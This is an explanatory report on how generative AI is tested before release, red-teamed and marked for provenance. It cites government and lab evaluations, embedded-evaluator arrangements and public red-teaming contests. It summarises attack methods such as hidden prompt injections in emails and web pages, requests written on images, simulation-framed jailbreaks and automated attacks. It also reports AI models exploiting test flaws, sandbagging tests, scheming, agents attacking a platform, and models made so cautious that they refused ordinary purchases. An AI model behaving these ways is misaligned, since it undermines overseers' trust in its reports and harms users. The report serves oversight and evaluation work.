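# Pre-deployment testing, red-teaming and content provenance for generative AI: how they work and what evidence supports each

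## What are these three measures, and what is each supposed to show?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. It can also produce false medical advice or a convincing photograph of something that never happened. Governments and researchers widely ask developers to take three measures against such outcomes. Before release, developers can measure what the software does (pre-deployment testing) and have people or programs attack it to find faults (red-teaming). They can also mark its output so that someone who later sees a picture can check where it came from (content provenance).

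### The terms, and one company

A hypothetical company is about to release a chatbot that also makes images. The product is built on a generative model, an AI model that produces new content resembling the data it learned from. When a user asks for a birthday card with a fox on it, the chatbot returns a picture that no person drew.

People, however, use a whole system, which consists of the model, the company's standing instructions and filters, any tools such as web search, and the app on the phone. The same model can be part of many systems. If a bank buys access to the model and builds a customer-service assistant with different instructions and filters, what the company learned about its own app may not be true of the bank's assistant.

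A system's safeguards are the parts meant to prevent misuse: training that makes the model decline certain requests, filters, account checks, and monitoring of how people use the product. For example, a filter might block a request for a nude picture of a named classmate.

Pre-deployment testing is any measurement of a model or system made before a release to inform that release. For example, a company's staff might have a chatbot summarise two hundred doctors' letters and count the summaries that contain an invented diagnosis. One common tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as a thousand school arithmetic problems with an answer key. Because the problems stay the same, the company can compare its new model with last year's or with a rival's. Governments have begun to run such tests themselves. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils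 new AI evaluation platform* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, would grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. Exclusive data are useful because a developer may have trained a model on public questions and their answers.

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a model or system misbehave to find its faults. A tester might tell a chatbot that she is a nurse and ask what dose of a painkiller would kill a patient, to see whether the story gets past the safeguards. Red-teamers can change their questions after each answer, unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model.

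Content provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The company could attach a signed record of the chatbot and the date to each image file (signed metadata), or hide a signal in the picture itself (a watermark).

Suppose that, a month after the release, a picture of a collapsed bridge spreads through a town, and the editor of the local newspaper wants to know whether the chatbot made it. The company's test results cannot help her, because they describe only what the system tends to produce. A provenance mark could show whether the picture came from the chatbot, but not how often the chatbot makes such pictures or whether a filter should have stopped this one. The mark also would not show whether the picture deceives anybody, because an artist may have made it openly to illustrate an article about neglected bridges.

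### Where the grouping comes from

These three different measures appear together in a US government document of July 2024, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). The profile applies the agency's general framework for managing AI risks, published in January 2023, to generative models. An executive order by President Biden had directed NIST to write it. The profile is voluntary but carries some weight. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) that numerous authorities had cited NIST's practices as a preferred way to address AI risks, and that following them is evidence of an organisation's efforts to reduce risk.

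The profile covers twelve risks, among them confidently stated falsehoods, abusive imagery and easier access to knowledge about weapons. NIST built most of its suggested actions around four "primary considerations": pre-deployment testing, content provenance, governance (the policies and oversight by which an organisation controls its use of AI) and incident disclosure (reporting cases in which an AI system contributed to harm). The four emerged from consultations with a public working group, so they reflect what the participants thought relevant rather than the results of a trial comparing them with other measures.

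NIST gave red-teaming a more limited role, listing it under "structured public feedback" with focus groups, surveys and field tests with users. It described red-teaming as an exercise that probes a system for flaws such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. According to NIST, such feedback is meant to show whether a system performs as intended and to check and calibrate more traditional measurements. A company that relied on red-teaming alone would therefore lack the measurements that red-teaming is meant to check.

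NIST attributed the weaknesses of current tests to a "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". It said organisations may use pre-deployment testing until "new and rigorous" methods for the early stages of development have matured. It wrote that current tests "may be inadequate, non-systematically applied", or mismatched to the settings in which people will use the product. One of its examples is giving models exams designed for humans, because passing a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that a system is reliable in that profession. NIST also warned that jailbreaking tests, in which testers look for inputs that get round the safeguards, may not assess reliability systematically. Results from benchmarks and laboratory conditions may not carry over to real use, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the answer and people use these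 products in many different circumstances.

The agency also cautioned that the quality of red-teaming results depends on the team's background and expertise, and that the results need additional analysis before an organisation uses them in governance and decision making. For example, a manager cannot tell from a list of forty shocking outputs how likely an ordinary customer is to see one, or whether anybody would be harmed.

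All of this is from 2024. NIST promised revisions as the field evolved and new evidence came in, but it had not replaced the profile by June 2026. Its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the July 26, 2024 release, with a notice that the parent framework "is being revised". Parts of the text are dated. On biological weapons, for example, NIST relied on research that found chatbots gave attack planners little help beyond what a search engine offers, and it limited that finding to the models of the time.

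NIST has published newer guidance in separate documents. In August 2026 it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments of AI systems. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST asked for comments on the definitions of those four words, among other matters, so the field's basic vocabulary was still unsettled two years after the profile. In an outline for a future testing standard, NIST also acknowledged that some characteristics of AI systems may be testable in theory but infeasible to address in practice. On November 24 it asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a model improves on what a person could do without it, which is what the question about biological weapons concerns.

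The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence" and does not refer to a new kind of technology. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that a White House order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

Incident disclosure has also developed since 2024, when NIST wrote that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. Two years later, NIST gathered more than 400 participants to discuss how to manage them. The resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists sharing information about incidents as future work. Without good records of what went wrong after a release, it is hard to tell whether the tests before it identified the right dangers.

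### Four claims

When a company announces that it has tested its chatbot, red-teamed it and marked its images, it could be claiming any of four things, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that the measure *finds faults*, and one confirmed case is enough to support it. If a tester gets the chatbot to produce a nude picture of a real person, the fault exists, however odd the wording of the prompt, and the company can start repairing it. Testing and red-teaming both aim to find faults. The corresponding claim for a provenance mark is that a checker can find the mark in pictures that carry it, since provenance does not search the system for faults.

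A larger claim is that the measure *estimates how common the faults are*. Decisions about risk depend on this, since NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Suppose staff ask the chatbot 2,000 questions about medicines and count 40 dangerous answers. The rate for those questions is 2 per cent. Customers will meet the same rate only if they ask about the same things, in similar words and proportions. A red team's results are even less reliable as an estimate of that rate, because its members choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. This is consistent with the profile, which discusses estimates of likelihood in real use under field testing with large groups of users, not under red-teaming. For provenance, the relevant error rates are the share of marked pictures in which the checker misses the mark and the share of unmarked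 pictures in which it reports one.

Both of these claims can be true of a measure that fails against a determined opponent, so its ability to withstand people trying to defeat it must be shown separately. Say the chatbot's filter stops 99 of 100 harmful requests that the staff wrote in an afternoon. Someone who badly wants the forbidden answer will look for requests like the one that got through, and he may have weeks to do it. People also have reasons to tamper with provenance marks. Someone might strip the mark from the bridge picture to pass it off as a photograph, or a politician might add one to a genuine photograph that embarrasses him so that it looks AI-generated. NIST recognised the problem and suggested using outside feedback, including red-teaming, to learn how adversaries affect provenance techniques. The company's red team could therefore attack the watermark as well as the chatbot.

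A developer may never be able to declare this kind of claim settled. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency presented it as support for a security model in which developers continuously monitor and update their systems. Under that model, a company that gets a good result on the day of release has to keep working to maintain it.

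The most ambitious claim is that the measure changes what happens in the world, so that fewer people come to harm or fewer believe a false picture. Evidence for this claim must include a comparison. NIST observed in a footnote on biased outputs that the notion of harm "presumes some baseline scenario" which the AI system makes worse, and the same reasoning applies to prevention. Showing that red-teaming prevented harm requires knowing what would have happened without it.

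Several steps must succeed along the way, and any of them can fail even after all the earlier ones have succeeded. The red team must find the fault, and the company must then fix it or hold back the release. The fix must work for real users, and people who wanted the forbidden output must not simply get it from another chatbot. For the bridge picture, the mark must survive until the picture reaches the newspaper, a program must display it, and the editor must look at it, understand it and decide differently because of it.

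NIST described such effects as possible. In the profile, provenance techniques "can" help to uphold public trust when organisations combine them with other means of accountability. The agency also advised organisations to study how people react to visible disclosures, which implies that those reactions were not yet known. In the August 2026 draft, NIST described the purpose of testing as giving evidence that systems can meet people's goals "while minimizing negative impacts". But in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues point out that evaluators run pre-deployment tests predominantly in controlled environments, and they call monitoring after release crucial for confirming that systems work as expected in real use. That monitoring is still at an early stage. The full report (NIST, 2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review, and it recorded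 repeated calls for guidance on basic methods such as field studies and incident tracking.

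## How is a generative model tested before release, and by whom?

Leading developers follow a similar sequence before a release. They identify the harms they are concerned about, choose tests for each, try to bring out everything the model can do, test the safeguards separately, and publish the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, divides the testing into two stages. A company's own staff first assess what the model can do, then the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Outside testers can join at either stage.

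The list of harms tested for tends to be short and to lean toward catastrophe. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asks outsiders to evaluate areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers' intentions). According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute covers similar areas but also studies effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. NIST's list also included more everyday faults. A developer can therefore test thoroughly for help with weapons and still know little about how often its chatbot invents a diagnosis.

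Testers then have to turn each harm into something they can score. To test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, they might build a practice network and see whether the model can reach a hidden file in it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state which claim such a test supports: that a model can do something, that its safeguards hold, or that it does better than another model. Comparing models requires identical conditions for each, while testing what one model can do requires the conditions that suit that model best.

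### Ability with the safeguards off, protection with them on

Bringing out a model's full ability (elicitation) takes work because performance depends heavily on the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness. The harness gives the model tools, keeps track of what it has done and lets it try again after a mistake. On OpenAI's practice networks, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed the earlier part of a long session so that the model did not lose track of what it was doing.

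A model's score also depends on how many tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) it may use in the test. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit in one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report a score that is still rising as a lower bound, since an attacker with more money might get better results from the same model.

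Safeguards also distort measurements of a model's ability. Suppose a company puts 100 dangerous chemistry questions to its finished chatbot, which refuses 90 and answers 10, 8 of them correctly. If the staff count refusals as failures, the score is 8 per cent, and they may conclude that the model is too weak at chemistry to be dangerous. With the safeguards off, the same model might answer 80 correctly. The company might then release the model with only light protection, and a user who got past the refusals could obtain the other 72 correct answers.

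The score of 80 came from the model without its safeguards, so reading it as a description of the product would be the opposite mistake. Ordinary customers use the model with refusals and filters in place, and most of them would get far less from it. The score shows what the safeguards have to block, and testing whether they block it requires an attack on the protected system. A good safeguard result on a weak model doesn't carry over to a stronger one, because the weak model may have been unable to produce the harmful answer even without safeguards.

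Testers therefore need more than one version of the model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, reported that outside assessors of GPT-5 could get a "helpful-only" version, with no filters and no training to decline harmful requests. The assessors also received early versions of GPT-5 Thinking and the final launch candidates.

Testers need to put the same effort into attacking a model's safeguards. When AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5, they found one attack that got forbidden cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's own coding tool to build a harness that applied the attack automatically over long sessions. If they had tried only simple requests, they could have shown only that the safeguards stop those. OpenAI adds that a test can exaggerate the danger if the testers have a far larger budget than any realistic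 attacker.

### What each kind of test measures

Benchmarks mostly measure knowledge. AISI has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in chemistry and biology, on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set. By 2025 the best models scored about 60 per cent higher than the biologists, which puts their score near 61 per cent. Yet the question sets alone would have overstated the models' ability, because models of the same period still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish, even though they could find the pieces.

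Agent tasks test more directly whether a model can do the work. The tester gives the model a goal and a set of tools, then leaves it to carry out the steps. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40 per cent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, expresses such results as a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model is likely to complete at a given level of reliability. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 in 2026 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers checked the successful runs and removed those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. Automatic scores for agent tasks can therefore be wrong by a factor of two if nobody reviews the runs.

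Other tasks have no answer key, so a person or another model has to judge the result. OpenAI has specialists try a model on real tasks from their own fields and give structured feedback. AISI asks models to write complete laboratory procedures and uses an AI judge to mark them from 1 to 10, because experts would take a long time to read hundreds of them. A mark below 5 means the procedure lacks an essential part. AISI checked the marks by having a selection of the procedures carried out in a laboratory.

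Unlike these tests, an uplift trial includes people in the role of someone who would misuse the model. Researchers give one group access to the model, give a comparison group only the resources they would have had without it, and set both groups the same task. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results.

AISI ran such a comparison by asking people with no scientific background to write a procedure for laboratory work with viruses. One group had AI models, while the comparison group could use only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. It would imply a success rate of about 34 per cent with AI if 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, or about 82 per cent if half had.

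Even the low end of that interval is a large effect, and it is hard to reconcile with the older research NIST relied on in 2024, which suggested that chatbots added little to a search engine. But AISI measured whether people could write a plausible document. Carrying out the procedure also takes equipment, materials and practical skill, so the trial cannot show how many participants would have succeeded.

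### Writing up the results

The developer publishes its results in a system card, a report released with the model. Outside evaluators may publish their own findings alongside it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two reports produced in partnership with the developers, one on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 26, 2026) and one on Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026).

For GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI ran the practice-network tests itself, and AISI attacked the cyber safeguards. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive model behaviour, tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo gave the model information suggesting that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, although its written reasoning often contained signs that it suspected a test.

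OpenAI wants reports on such tests to state the claim, the tasks, the exact version of the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted scores. Its list includes the running time of a test but not how many days the evaluators had access to the model. Readers need that number because a team that finds nothing in three days has given much weaker evidence than one that finds nothing in three months.

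Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also publishes risk reports that cover several models at once. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report describes the models' abilities and behaviour, the protections and the remaining danger for each type of risk. The report includes a model that the company had not released, which scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how far it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.

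METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's report described the situation as of July 15, and METR published its review on November 5, so the review could correct the public record but could not influence what Anthropic had decided in July.

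### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes give it models with reduced safeguards so it can look for national security threats. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found ways around a model's safeguards, which the company then repaired.

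SecureWorld does not mention any right for CAISI to publish its findings or any rule about who may redact them. The centre has no permanent legal standing. Its appointed director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Political pressure, like commercial pressure, can evidently compromise a tester's independence.

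The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. It publishes overall trends and says it does not aim to rank particular models or developers. It keeps the details of its most sensitive test tasks secret because a good test of dangerous knowledge would also help people who want to misuse that knowledge. AISI does not certify systems as safe because it considers the science "too nascent", and it describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses.

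### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this can be too late, because some of the worst accidents could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before its public release. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by questioning the model. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. The problem arose during development, well before a test of the finished model would have taken place.

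After that attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members use the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

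OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay at the company to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for bad behaviour that the company's tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training.

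The terms vary, and they determine how much the public can learn from each arrangement:

| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors of GPT-5, 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Early and final versions, some without safeguards | Tests of the released model, freely; work done before release, after company review | OpenAI, for work done before release |
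| METR at Anthropic (Anthropic, EconoTimes) | Employee-like, with internal tools | The results of its risk assessments | Anthropic, for some sensitive material |
| Apollo at OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Agreed models, training records and staff | Two reports, including what it could not assess | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (Transluce) | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Results on released models only | OpenAI, for non-public information |

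*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see what the public version leaves out.

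### How independent are they?

The simplest objection to OpenAI's programme is that it offers less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

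A deeper objection is that companies choose their own testers and can dismiss them. Outside safety testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

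Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard better than most auditors, since it takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on free access and tokens from developers to do this kind of work. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which should make it harder for any one friendly relationship to decide the outcome. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

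METR's record so far suggests that it does not simply approve what it is shown. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of the company's February risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

Redaction is the harder problem because it remains even if every evaluator is scrupulous. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D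 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers when a finding depended on something they could not see.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible but also suits its commercial interests. A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. In her December 4 reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to give the committee the full report and conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

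## How is red-teaming done, and what has it found?

Companies often keep their red-teaming confidential, so *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relies on interviews with 22 practitioners rather than observation of their work. Most of the public evidence comes from a few companies' own accounts, open competitions, government testers and interviews.

### The steps of a campaign

Microsoft has published an unusually full account of its methods in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer could send the user a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant might follow them and show the user a malicious link.

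A campaign against this assistant would begin by setting its scope, meaning which product to attack and which harms to look for. Microsoft's team starts from a harm, such as the theft of a user's data, and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The team also needs a threat model, which describes the person it is imitating and what that person wants and can do. The scammer, for example, can send email but cannot change the assistant's standing instructions. The model's abilities narrow the scope further, since there is little point in testing a small model with instructions in a cipher it cannot read.

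Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, list questions for a company to answer before red-teaming starts, including which version of the model the team will attack, what would count as success and how much risk is acceptable. A company that sets no limit on risk in advance can decide afterwards that whatever the team found is acceptable.

The company then recruits the team and decides what access to give it. Most teams can only send the model requests and read its answers, though experts sometimes get a version without safeguards. The testers try an attack, read the answer and adjust. With the email assistant, they might reword the hidden instructions or move them to another part of the message. They record each step so others can repeat the attack. They should also record how many attempts it took, because the same input can produce different answers.

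Next, someone has to rate how serious each fault is. This is fairly simple for a conventional security fault, which engineers can usually reproduce and explain. A harmful answer is harder to rate. The team may not know why the model gave it or how often similar prompts would produce it, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. Microsoft's team thinks a harmful answer to a user who asked innocently is probably worse than the same answer to someone who worked to get it.

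Microsoft's red team only reports faults, and the product's developers repair them. For the email assistant, the developers could filter incoming messages or train the model to rank the company's instructions above anything it reads in a document. The red team should then repeat the original attack, try variations of it, and check that the repair has not caused a new problem. Feffer and colleagues mention repairs that made models so cautious that they refused to help someone buy a can of Coke.

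### Who does the attacking

NIST lists four kinds of red team: members of the general public, experts, a combination of the two, and people working with AI. Members of the public bring experience that a company's staff may lack. For example, a parent might ask a homework chatbot a question that the company's engineers would not think of. NIST expects members of the public to be more effective in large groups.

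Such people are relatively cheap to recruit, but they usually have little time. In the crowd campaigns that Feffer and colleagues examined, participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept producing whichever kind of harm was easiest. Harder attacks can therefore go untried, and even enthusiasts often get stuck on them. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day hacking contest with 217 active players. About 98 per cent solved the introductory task, but only about 34 per cent solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

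Experts can judge a model's answers as well as provoke them. A chemist can tell whether a chatbot's instructions would work, but Microsoft's team found that AI judges, though good at spotting hate speech, are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Expert campaigns also last longer. Two of the companies that Feffer and colleagues studied reported red-teaming for six to seven months before a release, although none published the full cost. The company chooses which fields the experts come from, and they can easily miss harms outside those fields.

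In a combined team, experts might check or correct the prompts that members of the public write. This takes more expert time but gives broader coverage. Feffer and colleagues found no campaign that gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources. They think such a campaign might find a wider variety of faults, though experts would still have to assess the results.

Red-teamers who use AI can test more for less money. Microsoft built a program called PyRIT that rewrites a tester's prompt in many ways, runs the attacks and scores the answers. It can also repeat an attack enough times for testers to estimate how likely a particular failure is. People still choose the targets and judge the difficult cases.

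Some programs run attacks with hardly any human help. The best evidence on how they compare with people comes from a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examined 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on the site's 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their attack eventually solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, against 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, those who succeeded by hand did so faster.

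The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of automation, because users chose whether to automate and those who could write a program may have been more skilled to begin with. The researchers also had to guess who had automated. One of their rules counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the gap partly reflects persistence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that the average human attacker is a poor basis for comparison, because many entries in open contests come from beginners or people sending spam.

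Human ideas and automation seem to work best together. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that can invent attacks as well as use known ones. Against one open model, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time using only attacks it invented, 75 per cent using only attacks devised by people, and at least 82 per cent using both. Feffer and colleagues point out that the automatic classifiers used to recognise successful attacks are trained on existing collections of offensive replies, which cover only certain kinds of harm. A program that relies on them can therefore find thousands of insults but miss politely worded answers that would seriously damage someone's health.

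### What the attacks have found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public red-teaming competition on record at the time. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models, including several not yet released. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools, such as a web shop or a store of medical records. AI judges scored the entries, and government experts could review disputed ones. In one scenario, participants got a shopping agent to buy a gun even though its instructions said the user was 14.

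The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as a web page, worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct requests. The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the contest.

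A later competition set attackers the harder task of making an agent do something harmful while keeping any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions to mark another message, about an urgent contract deadline, as read. If the attack worked, the user got a normal-looking summary of the inbox and missed the deadline. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

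The organisers made the attacks easier by showing participants the whole conversation and telling them exactly which action to aim for. The percentages therefore do not measure how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use, and they are not a simple safety ranking either, for reasons given in the next section. But the competition did establish that the faults exist. Successes against each model also accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout, so the participants had not run out of faults to find when the contest ended.

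A few participants produced many of the successful attacks. One supplied all 63 in the most versatile group of attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation that the attacker could control. With small changes, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The main benefit of recruiting many participants may be a better chance of including someone like this.

Microsoft's team tested a wider range of products, carrying out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. It often succeeded with simple methods. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same requests were written on an image. The team also connected a chatbot to speech software and showed that the combination could run a phone scam from start to finish. Another operation found a fault that had little to do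 with AI. A video-processing service used an outdated component, and an attacker could gain access to internal systems with a specially made video file.

Microsoft selected these cases, so they cannot show how many faults a typical product has. But a test of the model alone would have missed the outdated video component, which is why a company should attack the whole system.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how much work it takes its experts to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets forbidden answers to many different harmful requests. By late 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested. The answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

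The effort needed to get past a system's safeguards can rise quickly, however. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological weapons and other misuse of biology. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known method, but more than 7 hours and a new method to break the later one.

Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and biology is among the areas that developers defend most heavily. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the same model could be much easier to break on other subjects, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

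### Were the faults repaired?

There is much less public evidence about repairs than about attacks. Microsoft says the developers of the video service updated the component and isolated it from the network, but the published case does not report a second attack to test the repair. For its Phi-3 language models, the company alternated rounds of attack and repair, aiming to continue until the models could withstand a wide range of attacks.

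Feffer and colleagues examined six early campaigns, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Anthropic's first two Claude models. Every campaign found problematic behaviour, but none led the company to decide against releasing the model. The companies proposed or made various repairs but often gave few details, so outsiders could seldom tell whether a problem had been properly fixed. Feffer and colleagues suspect that conflicting interests play a part. A company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it.

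AISI's comparison is better evidence that repairs can help. AISI attributes the longer attack times to extra layers of protection and to companies' greater efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. The experts still got through, however, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think the most a developer can expect is to make attacks harder, not impossible. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it.

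The organisers of the 2026 competition gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. They also tried a selection of successful attacks on a newer Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not part of the competition. The attacks worked 16 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This improvement does not show that Google had fixed the specific faults, because the newer model differed in many other ways. Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked against, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a fault has been fixed.

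When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a private copy, and the developer cannot patch faults in those copies. AISI notes that users can also cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object to offering it as the answer to every possible risk. They say this "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

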